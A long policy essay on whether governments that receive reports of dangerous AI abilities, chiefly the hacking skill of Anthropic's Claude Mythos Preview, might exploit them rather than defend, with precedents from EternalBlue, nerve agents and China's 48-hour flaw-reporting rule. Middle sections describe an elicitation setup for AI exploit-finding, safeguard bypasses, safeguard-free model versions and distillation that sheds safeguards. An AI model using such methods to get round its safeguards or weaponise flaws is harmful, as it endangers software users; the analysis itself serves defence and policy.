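# The Risk That Governments Exploit Reported AI Capabilities Instead of Defending Against Them

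## Why the same government both defends against and exploits a discovery

Governments ask the companies and researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) to warn them when a model shows a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software and breaking in through them. Officials want the warning so that they can get the flaws fixed, harden the power grid and tighten access to the model. But most governments also run hacking operations to guard against foreign threats, steal secrets or disrupt adversaries, as Healey and Daniel note in *After the Flood* (2026), an article on US policy towards software flaws. A warning that a developer sends to help defenders may therefore also reach government hackers, and the worry is that their needs will take priority over defence.

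### From flaw to patch

An office might use a program to share files between its computers. Every message the program receives starts with a number giving the message's length, and the program uses that number without checking it. A researcher sends a message with a false length, and the program crashes. The flaw she has found only lets her crash the program so far, but with more work she may be able to write a message that makes it run her commands. She would then have an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses a flaw to break into or control a system.

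Security people call a flaw a zero-day if the program's maker does not know about it and so has not released a patch, a corrected piece of the program that users install. EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, a briefing by a US privacy group, traces the name to the zero days the maker has to fix the flaw before somebody can use it.

The usual next step is coordinated disclosure. The researcher privately tells the maker, who releases a patch before either of them publishes the details. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes a similar system for AI, quotes a common guide that describes a finder who keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. A go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help pass messages. The patch protects only those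 who install it. Attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, so users who are slow to install the patch are in more danger after its release than before.

Now suppose the researcher sells her flaw to an intelligence agency, which keeps it secret. Agencies do buy such flaws. EPIC cites a *Washington Post* report that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, spent $25 million on zero-days in 2013. The agency that buys her flaw can use her exploit against a foreign ministry until someone fixes the program. But the maker sends the same patch to all its customers, so the agency cannot have the flaw fixed in its own country's hospitals without losing its access to the ministry. To keep that access, it has to leave everybody exposed and hope that no one else finds the flaw or steals the exploit.

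That hope failed in the case of EternalBlue, a tool the NSA built to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017), people at the agency thought the flaw dangerous enough to consider telling Microsoft, but kept using the tool while they debated. After someone stole the tool, the NSA alerted Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. About a month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the tool online. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their data and demanded payment in Bitcoin. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published within days, describes an attack that started in the United Kingdom and Spain and quickly spread worldwide.

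People disagree about who was to blame. Fortune (2017) reported that security experts thought the NSA had acted responsibly by warning Microsoft before the leak, and that the Shadow Brokers and the users who had not installed the patch were more directly responsible. That is a fair account of May 2017, when the patch had been available for two months, but not of the years before March, when no patch existed.

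### One agency, two missions

The US government accepts some of this exposure because undisclosed flaws can help it gather intelligence. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, made the official case in April 2014, just after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had secretly used Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, for two years. The government denied the report. In *Heartbleed*, Daniel (2014) wrote that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or the theft of intellectual property, or that might reveal worse flaws which hackers are already using against American networks. He also wrote that disclosure is clearly in the national interest in most cases, and that building a huge stockpile of secret flaws would not be. He argued for exceptions, which the government grants through the Vulnerabilities Equities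 Process (VEP).

Police want exploits too. EPIC describes a child-pornography investigation in which the FBI used a flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser to get into as many as 1,300 computers, which led to 135 arrests. Few people would object to the purpose, yet keeping the flaw secret left every other Firefox user at risk. Mozilla therefore wanted to know about it, but the judge in one suspect's case refused to let the company intervene. The same judge ruled that the government could not use the resulting evidence unless it revealed the flaw.

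In the United States the conflict is sharpest at the NSA, because it has both jobs. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* page lists foreign signals intelligence (collecting other countries' communications) alongside cybersecurity products and services. According to the page, the agency also "enables computer network operations," belongs to the Department of War and supports troops in the field. It secures military communications and produces the codes that guard the country's weapons systems. The agency's cybersecurity arm lists seven core functions on NSA's site. Most are plainly defensive, such as warning of threats and running the agency's share of nuclear command-and-control security, but one is "combined defense/offence operations" with government partners, which the NSA does not explain there.

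Spying and protection conflict more when a government's own country uses the same products as its targets. For a long time this conflict was much smaller. The Soviet Union used its own communications equipment, so breaking into it put no American company at risk, as Healey (2016) recounts in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. With the internet, friends and enemies came to run the same or nearly the same products. An earlier Shadow Brokers release, in August 2016, contained exploits for security products made by Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, which American companies and infrastructure operators rely on. It also contained exploits for a firewall by the Chinese firm TopSec, but Healey is much less troubled by those because few people in the United States use it.

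Other US agencies fall more to one side. Healey puts the military, the intelligence agencies and law enforcement among those with a use for exploits, and the departments of Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security among the defenders, but notes that Homeland Security also contains police agencies. Individuals don't always want what their agency's role would suggest. Healey and Daniel write that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the makers to know about them.

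### What a capability report is

A capability report is a warning to a government that an AI model can do something dangerous, along with any evidence the sender attaches. An ordinary flaw report concerns one flaw in one product, which the product's maker can fix. But a report that a model can find such flaws by itself concerns every program that anyone might point the model at, including programs whose makers don't know the model exists. No single company can fix that, which is a large part of why the report goes to a government.

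*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, describes how such reporting might work in the United States. It covers capabilities that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful hacking, or let a model evade human control. Those who report, called finders, include developers, outside evaluators they hire, independent researchers and government testers. A report would identify the model and its developer, fully describe the tests and results, list the protective measures in place or planned, and state how much computing power was used to train the model. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and the techniques behind it, because these are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a rival system.

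Early warning is meant to give defenders time to prepare. Training a model of a given strength gets cheaper every year, so an ability that only one company has today will spread to others, some of them careless or hostile. Until then, defenders have a head start, as long as hostile actors don't know about the ability or can't get access to a model that has it. In the proposal's example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become far better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells a central government office, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect such systems. CISA checks the finding and alerts the National Security Council. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in one sector after another so that the owners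 can patch them. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later and uses it to attack the United States, the attacks achieve very little.

Everyone in that story defends, but nothing in the model requires them to. The same proposal notes that the ability to find zero-days can be used either to cripple infrastructure or to patch it. It also suggests that governments credibly signal to other countries that they do not intend to weaponise what they have learned, which would be pointless if nobody suspected that they might.

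The US government has since moved beyond written reports. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA has determined to pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. The order's practical measures are mainly defensive and include a clearinghouse that the Treasury sets up with the NSA, CISA and others to find flaws and coordinate patches. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, nevertheless summarises the order as having agencies assess how advanced models might serve offensive as well as defensive operations. The order itself refers only to "advanced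 cyber capabilities" and does not specify whose purposes they will serve.

Outsiders' reports could lead to decisions about secrecy long before these models existed. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), an earlier VEP document made public through a lawsuit, covered flaws that companies and foreign allies had disclosed to the government as well as those that its own staff and contractors had found. A company that reported an unknown flaw in good faith could therefore prompt a discussion about whether to keep it secret.

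### The risk in four links

Offensive use means using the reported information, or the model itself, for hacking, espionage, sabotage or weapons development. A capability report leads to offensive use at the expense of defence only if four conditions are all met.

1. The report reaches an agency with an offensive mission. The sender may address it there, or a civilian office may pass it on.
2. It contains something useful that the agency lacked. A bare statement that a model is good at hacking adds little for an agency that has already tested the model.
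3. No rule or cost stops offensive use. A law or a contract might, and so might the fear that developers will stop reporting.
4. That use delays or displaces defence. A patch comes late, a warning does not go out, or the analysts and computing time that defenders needed go to other work.

The harm is no more likely than the least likely of these links, so a safeguard that reliably breaks one link is enough to prevent it. But the links influence each other. An agency that stands to gain a lot from a report has more reason to seek it out and to look for a way around the rules. The following sections discuss each link in turn, starting with what an attacker could learn from a report.

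People often confuse two complaints in disputes on this subject. One is that a government exploits a discovery as well as defending against it, and the other is that it exploits the discovery instead of defending against it. The two are hard to separate when the discovery is a single flaw in common software, because the exploit works only while the flaw stays unfixed. Even then, it matters how long the government delays disclosure. Daniel asked agencies that wanted to withhold a flaw, among other questions, whether they could use it briefly and then disclose it.

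Defence and exploitation are much easier to separate when the discovery is an AI model's ability. An agency could run a model over the software in American hospitals and report every flaw to the maker, then run the same model over a foreign weapon system and keep what it finds. Healey's example is a zero-day in the Russian S-400 air defence missile system, which the NSA could keep secret without asking Homeland Security. Keeping such flaws secret would not leave any hospital worse off. But if the agency hid how capable the model was so that its targets would not prepare, hospitals would not prepare either.

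Proof that an agency used a reported ability to spy on a foreign ministry therefore does not show that anyone at home waited longer for a patch. Showing that offence displaced defence requires comparing when the agency knew of the problem with when the people who could have fixed or prepared for it found out. For EternalBlue, the gap was roughly five years. A government that can show it patched promptly has answered the charge of neglecting defence, but not the objection of a developer who never agreed to help with espionage. That objection concerns the third link, the rules on use.

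## What a capability report gives an attacker

A capability report may state only that a model can break into web browsers, or it may also include the prompts that got the model to do it, working exploits, or a login to the model itself. The claim alone is of little use to an agency with hackers, which would gain far more from the exploits. The list below ranks the usual contents roughly from least to most useful to such an agency.

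| Content | What an agency could do with it | How long the value lasts | Who needs it for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare finding that a model can do something | Decide to build or buy the same ability | Months, until others have it too | Everyone who has to prepare |
| Test scores | Choose jobs for the model and budget for them | Until the next strong model | Officials judging how urgent the problem is |
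| Elicitation method | Get more out of any model it can already use | Often longer than the model itself | Testers and people hunting for flaws |
| Safeguard bypass | Get a public model to do work it normally refuses | Until the developer fixes it, or indefinitely on copied models | The model's developer |
| Unpatched flaws, exploits, recipes for a toxin or pathogen | Use them at once | Flaws: until users install the patch. Recipes: indefinitely | The product's maker, or a few specialists |
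| Access to the model | Produce new flaws and exploits on demand | As long as access lasts | Testers, and makers searching their own code |

This ranking depends on what the agency already has. If the agency can run the model, a better way of using the model may be more useful than any single exploit.

### What each item is worth

Even knowing only that an ability exists helps an attacker a little, because an agency can then spend money on getting it without fear of a dead end. That advantage lasts perhaps half a year. The AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen hacking tests, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits. Barry, in *Open-weight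 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best model anyone can download and run scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Agencies that follow the field may not gain even that. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that the latest models' skill at finding flaws continued a trend of nearly two years. He runs an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. His evidence concerns programming and finding flaws, whereas Epoch AI's seven-month figure mostly concerns exploiting them. Defenders need the bare finding more than anything else in the report, because without it they have no reason to prepare.

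Test scores help a planner decide which jobs to give the model, but they go out of date quickly. In the system card, the document that describes a model's tests, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 puzzles it tried from a hacking test called Cybench on all ten attempts, so Cybench can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Costs are more informative. An attacker can use them to budget, but defenders can also use them to work out which attackers will soon be able to afford the same capability.

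An elicitation method is the combination of prompts, tools and set-up that brings out a model's full ability at a task. It can matter as much as the choice of model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, cites British government tests in which models did up to 59% better at simulated attacks when their allowance rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It adds that weaker models in purpose-built systems have outperformed stronger ones. Human skill also matters. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings. One of these companies, Palo Alto Networks, had a false alarm rate of about 30%, which fell after it trained the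 model on the systems it was searching.

Anthropic offers the search tools it built with its Mythos Preview partners only to security teams at qualifying customers, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), its update on the partner programme. An agency that learns a good method from a report can use it with the next model, including one from a developer that would never have agreed to help. People who look for flaws to fix them also need the method, but a power company that only has to install patches sooner does not.

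A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Some governments wouldn't need one, because a developer can give them access with safeguards removed or not enforced. Anthropic has a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards, which it uses in some tests, and it did not block partners' requests to the ordinary version even when its misuse detectors fired. In May it announced a scheme that lets security professionals who pass a check use its public models without certain safeguards. But a bypass would be useful to an agency that a developer has turned away, or that wants to use a foreign company's model without asking. Only the developer can fix the flaw, so other defenders just need to know that the safeguards can be bypassed.

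Hackers can use a report's concrete outputs the same day, and small differences in detail matter a lot. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David, 2026) gave three other models the files that contained flaws from Mythos Preview's published results. The models found the right flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts, and usually failed because they settled too early on another plausible problem in the same file. When the security company AISLE instead supplied the flawed code itself, all eight models it tested spotted a memory error in the FreeBSD operating system, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

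A written description can be almost as revealing as the code. In the CyberGym test, a model receives a general description of a known flaw and has to trigger it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did this 83% of the time on a single try. Some of those successes may come from memory, since people had already published the flaws. Still, a developer who describes an unpatched flaw in a paragraph but leaves out the exploit probably withholds very little from an agency with a model that strong. Even the file name is worth withholding, because six in 54 is a low rate but an agency could make thousands of attempts.

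Access to the model is more valuable to an attacker than anything else because it can be used repeatedly to find new flaws. IAPS points out that a state with enough computing power need not keep a stock of zero-days, since it could find flaws on demand in whatever software a target runs. If a patch blocks one exploit, the state can try to find another. Software makers also need access to find flaws in their own products, so AI developers can't simply refuse it to everyone.

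### Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it also published a long technical account. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to work overnight on a way to run their own commands on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit by morning.

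The team put a program and its source code on a system isolated from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. This method is simple enough that a competent agency could devise it without help, which weakens the case for keeping elicitation methods secret, at least for the strongest models.

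These are the main figures:

- In a test on part of the Firefox browser, without the browser's outer protections, the model wrote 181 working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had managed two in several hundred attempts.
- Across roughly a thousand open-source projects (whose code anyone can read), it seized full control of ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 never got that far.
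- A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. They turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely.
- From a list of 100 known Linux flaws, the model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them.
- Security contractors checked 198 of its flaw reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

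Outside evidence supports Anthropic's figures on writing exploits better than its figures on finding flaws. Epoch AI notes that companies recorded far more serious flaws after April, but were also suddenly spending far more on looking for them, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones. An agency reading Anthropic's account therefore has more reason to take seriously the exploit-writing than the number of flaws found.

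Over 99% of the flaws had no patch on the day of publication, so Carlini and colleagues gave details of very few. They explained several that developers had fixed, including a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take over a file server. To demonstrate more elaborate attacks, they explained two that exploit Linux flaws patched over a year earlier. Both need a permission that most well-secured machines disable. They withheld everything else, including the browser exploits and a way to bypass a smartphone's lock screen.

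The team printed hashes in place of many of the withheld files. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or make a different file with the same hash. When Anthropic publishes a file, readers can therefore check that the company already had it in April. Until then, the hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files could be empty.

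A confidential version with nothing removed might have given a government the names of the affected products, details of thousands of serious unpatched flaws, and the exploits. The headline finding and the scores would have added nothing, since anyone could read them on 7 April. One exploit that Anthropic held back is a web page that lets an attacker write directly to the core of the operating system on any visitor's computer. An intelligence agency could have used that immediately, and police would have wanted the lock-screen bypass.

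Much of that material would have stayed useful to an attacker for months. By 22 May, makers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, and some open-source maintainers had asked the company to slow down. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws on its public dashboard and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in all. Makers had probably patched somewhat more than 629, since they don't always announce a fix, but most of the reported flaws were evidently still open.

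Anthropic is shortening its 90-day deadline for publishing details of the flaws it reports. For flaws reported from January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days after reporting for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a patch comes out. Earlier publication gives an agency with a confidential copy of the report less time when few others know about the flaw, but publishing before a patch exists also lets other attackers exploit it.

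### Where the comparison with software flaws breaks down

A single unpatched flaw in a capability report is no different from any other zero-day, and an agency can't both keep using it and get it fixed. Slow patching makes that choice less strict, because hackers can keep exploiting the slowest victims long after disclosure. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment installed patches monthly or more often. It also cites figures showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

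Announcing a model's general ability doesn't disable it. Mythos Preview was as good at finding flaws on 8 April, after Anthropic had announced it publicly, as it had been on 6 April. A government with access to the model loses only surprise, because its targets may now patch faster or disconnect old machines. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The same decision about a general ability therefore has very little effect on whether a government can exploit it.

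Defenders can still make the ability less useful to attackers by running the model on their own code first. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic, and a foreign agency using the same model on Firefox now will presumably find fewer. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had reportedly already run several AI scanners over their code. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. But each product has to be protected separately, by a maker with access to a good model and people to write the patches, and this work doesn't protect software that a foreign army wrote for itself.

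Developers can fix a safeguard bypass on some models, as they would a flaw, but on others it persists like a general ability. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can retrain it or add a filter, and the bypass stops working for everybody. An agency that wants to keep using the bypass therefore has a reason to keep quiet about it, just as with a zero-day. If someone has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or the developer has published them, the developer can't repair the copies in circulation, and the bypass keeps working on all of them. Meserole describes another way around safeguards, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The abilities carry over without the safeguards, so whoever runs the new model may not need a bypass.

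### Biological, chemical and nuclear findings

In biology and chemistry, a report may contain the hazardous knowledge itself. A recipe for a more contagious virus doesn't expire, and no manufacturer can issue a patch that protects people from it, so a developer who includes one in a report can't undo the mistake later. Vaccines and checks on who orders DNA make the recipe harder to use, but vaccines take time to develop and the checks work only where suppliers carry them out.

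How much a reader could do with such knowledge depends on their expertise, equipment and materials. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these to the rungs of a ladder, with each actor starting at a different height and AI adding rungs. In one study it cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But carrying out a protocol takes much more than writing one. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the work.

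Those results are little reassurance about a state weapons programme, which already has laboratories, materials and trained staff. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview might save even experts substantial time on known biological and chemical weapons, but that it fell short of helping skilled teams create new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. For a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic called the second judgement "much less clear" and thought the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Government laboratories are such groups, so a government warned about bioterrorists may be far more able to use the warning's contents than the terrorists are.

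Nuclear findings are less alarming in this respect because a report cannot supply enriched uranium. CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could reduce the remaining obstacles for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors, for instance by helping them arrange centrifuges. An established nuclear power would probably learn little from a report on this, so the greater danger is that a copy reaches a state still trying to build its first bomb.

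For all of these weapons, a developer can report which step the model makes easier, for whom, and how its answers compared with an expert's, without including the answers themselves. The think tank similarly advises disclosing enough about methods and limitations for auditing, but no instructions. Someone outside the company still has to read the answers, because otherwise the finding depends on trusting the developer. A few specialists could read them on the developer's premises and confirm the result without taking a copy away.

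### What to put in a first report

A first report has to get defenders moving, and they can start with very little:

- the model, its developer, and a person who can answer questions quickly
- the kind of task the model can do and the kind of product or material it concerns, such as web browsers or industrial controllers
- how often it succeeds, what an attempt costs and how much skill the user needs
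- who can use the model now, and when more people will be able to
- whether safeguards stop ordinary users from getting the same result, without an explanation of how anyone got round them
- who outside the company has checked the finding
- hashes of the evidence that the developer is keeping back

With that much information, a civilian agency can warn operators of exposed systems, push for faster patching and arrange for software makers to get access.

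The rest can wait until someone asks for it and gives a reason. Individual flaws should go directly to the software's makers, who sometimes need the exploit too. Carlini and colleagues might have judged the FreeBSD flaw unexploitable from the source code alone, and only the model's attempt to exploit it showed that the usual defences didn't apply. Details of a bypass should go to the model's developer. A government tester who has to reproduce the result can request the elicitation method, but access to the model needs a separate agreement.

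Anthropic already releases information in stages through its public ledger of flaws. Until it notifies a maker, outsiders see only a hash and a date. It then adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. A reporting channel could follow the same steps, with each release tied to a defender's next action.

If officials object that they can't commit money and staff based on a summary, independent checking is a better answer than handing over the files. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard and confirmed 94% as real, which is persuasive evidence that doesn't name any product. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, but Epoch AI found that some of them had been looking at results from an early, weaker version of the model. Officials who want more evidence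 can bring their own test software and watch the model work on it.

Leaving details out of a report protects least when the receiving government can already run the model. Its own staff could use a one-paragraph prompt and $20,000 of computing to find dozens of flaws that no developer had told them about.

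## Earlier cases in which reports to governments fed weapons or hacking

Long before AI models made dangerous discoveries, companies and scientists were reporting their own to governments, and some of those governments used what they learned to build weapons or hack people. The known cases are few and unrepresentative. Most came to light because a regime fell, someone leaked files or a rival's analysts investigated, while a report that officials used only for defence leaves little trace. The cases show how reports can lead to weapons or hacking, which is most of what the designer of a reporting channel needs from them, but they can't show how often this happens.

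### Nerve agents from pesticide research

Gerhard Schrader was a chemist looking for new insecticides at the German company IG Farben. He first made tabun on 23 December 1936, according to the Collaborative for Health and Environment's *Gerhard Schrader*. The compound was far too poisonous to spray on crops. It was the first of the nerve agents, which kill by preventing the body from switching off the signals between nerves and muscles.

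A Nazi decree required inventors to report anything with military potential. Schrader understood what he had found and told the Army Weapons Office in Berlin, according to Lockwood, who has written a history of insects in warfare. The army tested the new compounds as weapons and began building factories, according to Scientific American. Historians usually estimate that its tabun plant at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland, had produced about 12,000 tonnes by 1945. A second plant, meant to make Schrader's later discovery, sarin, was not yet working when Soviet forces captured it.

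The purpose of the decree was to find weapons, so nobody diverted Schrader's report from its purpose. That makes tabun a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears, since a developer who sends a capability report today means it as a warning. Germany also never used its stockpile against the Allies. The University of Birmingham's *Nerve gas* gives as one reason that the Germans wrongly assumed the Allies had nerve agents too, because the principles behind them were common knowledge.

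The same sequence occurred in Britain after the war, without such a decree. Chemists at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) developed a pesticide called amiton, but ICI had to withdraw it from sale because it was too toxic. Porton Down, the government's chemical weapons research centre, took up the research. A government site at Nancekuke later produced amiton under the name VG as part of its work on nerve gas. The Countess of Mar asked in a parliamentary question why the site had done this and what patent fees it had paid to make ICI's product (Hansard, *HL Deb 11 April 1994 vol 553 cc77-8WA*, 1994).

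VG belongs to the V series, whose best-known member is VX. Scientific American traces VX to work in 1952 at an ICI laboratory, which passed the compound to Porton Down, whereas the University of Bristol's *The History of Nerve Agents* traces it to Porton Down itself. Both say Britain then gave the secret to the United States, and *The History of Nerve Agents* says it did so in exchange for American information. On 13 March 1968, VX escaped from a US Army proving ground in Utah and killed more than 3,000 sheep grazing 27 miles away.

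By then Britain had renounced chemical weapons. ICI could not have used a promise from Porton Down about its own conduct to predict what the American army might do. A developer today is in the same position if its government shares intelligence with allies.

Writers on AI often cite a different precedent, the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein signed for President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted most of it, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In the letter, Einstein asked Roosevelt to keep in touch with the physicists, help fund their experiments and secure a supply of uranium. Einstein and Szilard wanted a government programme and got one, so officials did not turn this warning to their own ends. But the case shows how little say a sender has later on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, yet work on the bomb continued, and in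 July Szilard petitioned President Harry Truman not to use it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender.

### China's 48-hour rule

The closest case in software is a Chinese regulation that makes reporting compulsory. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued it on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) lists standard security duties, such as ensuring that flaws are patched promptly and guiding users on precautions. It also lists an unusual one, which is that a maker must report each flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering it, usually before a patch exists. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide for lawyers, still lists the rule as part of Chinese law.

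Foreign descriptions often make the rule sound stricter than it is. Microsoft's annual report on digital threats (2022) described a system in which the government reviews a flaw before the product's owner hears of it. But SecurityWeek, citing the *South China Morning Post*, noted that companies must report flaws in their own software and are only "encouraged" to report flaws in other people's. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study, found that independent researchers have no express duty to report either. Researchers may not publish details before a patch is out unless the maker and the ministry agree, so in practice they tell the maker, which must then tell the state within two days.

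Either way, the ministry learns of nearly every flaw that anyone in China finds. On the milder reading, though, Chinese officials learn of a flaw before the software's users do but not before its maker, who can already be working on a patch.

The rule also covers foreign companies that do business in China, and Cary and Del Rosso found that some were complying. So an American AI developer could report a flaw to the product's maker, as coordinated disclosure recommends, and the maker might then have to report it to Beijing within 48 hours.

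Cary and Del Rosso pieced together what happens next from membership lists, procurement documents and the databases' own websites. A report can reach China's intelligence service in four steps:

1. The maker enters the flaw in a database that the industry ministry runs.
2. The ministry passes it to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies. The rule requires both transfers.
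3. CNCERT/CC puts it in its own database and shares that database with technical partners, who are meant to build protection into the services they sell.
4. One of those partners is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Others include Topsec, an army contractor with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem, and a Shanghai university centre that works on both attack and defence.

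Each step has a respectable defensive reason, and the report can arrive without any official breaking a rule. The police ministry, which is one handover from the maker, also hacks targets inside China.

The Ministry of State Security also gets flaws more directly, through a second national database that it runs, CNNVD. Member companies must submit a quota of flaws each year. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 people to look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. CNNVD had 15 member companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso added up the quotas and estimated that members supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. This estimate would be too high if companies missed their quotas. Of the 103 companies they identified as members of the industry ministry's databases, 48 also belong to CNNVD.

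The same study also describes some defensive benefits. If security companies can read everything in the ministry's database, they can learn to detect attacks on a flaw before its patch exists, which American companies mostly can't do. The ministry also has a team that helps mobile app makers fix flaws.

Cary and Del Rosso's evidence that defenders have lost out concerns industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in such systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been telling the makers about flaws, patches and public notices should have followed. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it submitted flaws in its own products but received no reports of flaws that others had found in them. This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on a publication count and one anonymous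 company. The count may have fallen because researchers sent less to a voluntary database once a compulsory one existed.

### How much of that access turned into hacking

All of this is good evidence that Chinese spies can read the reports. It does not show that they have used a particular report to hack anyone, though writers have been less cautious on that point. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for the US Congress, states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Cary and Del Rosso wrote that the ministry "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws its members report for offensive use, and that hacking organisations with access to the reports would be negligent not to use them to equip their operators. This argument from motive is strong, because the ministry has the means and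 nothing obvious to stop it, but it does not identify a victim.

Microsoft was more careful in its 2022 report, writing that the rule "might enable" officials to stockpile flaws and that greater use of zero-days by hackers based in China "likely reflects" the rule's first full year. It described five flaws that Chinese state hackers had been the first to exploit, but did not trace any of them to a report under the rule. Microsoft had found hackers attacking one of the five, in a SolarWinds file-transfer program, by July 2021, before the rule took effect. Risky Biz News, a security newsletter, wrote that nobody had yet found solid evidence for the theory.

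Later counts showed a fall. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the American security company Recorded Future, counted twelve zero-days in reported Chinese use in 2023 and five in 2024. When the report was written in 2025, the company attributed to China ten of the 104 found worldwide so far that year. It acknowledged that outsiders may be seeing less, but suggested that China is now saving its best flaws for a crisis. It also said that Chinese institutions disclose fewer flaws than before, even as more of them join the research programmes. That explanation may be right, but analysts have now read both a rise and a fall in observed attacks as signs that the rule supplies flaws to Chinese hackers, so the counts are weak evidence that it does.

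An older study, Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, compared how quickly China's CNNVD and the American national database listed 17,940 flaws that became public between September 2015 and September 2017. Although CNNVD belongs to an intelligence service, it listed flaws an average of 13 days after they became public, compared with 33 days for the American database. The company then picked out 268 exceptions, which the American database had listed within six days and CNNVD only after more than four weeks. Serious flaws made up 43% of these, compared with about a third of all flaws.

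One exception was a flaw in Microsoft Office that CNNVD listed 57 days after it became public. During those weeks, a suspected Chinese group was using it against analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry had probably delayed the listing so that the flaw could be exploited for longer.

Recorded Future also checked 32 flaws that malware linked to Chinese state hackers had exploited. CNNVD was first to list only one, though its usual record would predict about 13. The same check on 13 flaws linked to a hacking group associated with the NSA weakens this finding, because CNNVD was first on only two of those. The American database seems to list exploited flaws quickly, whoever the hackers are, and the remaining difference between the two results could easily be chance in samples this small.

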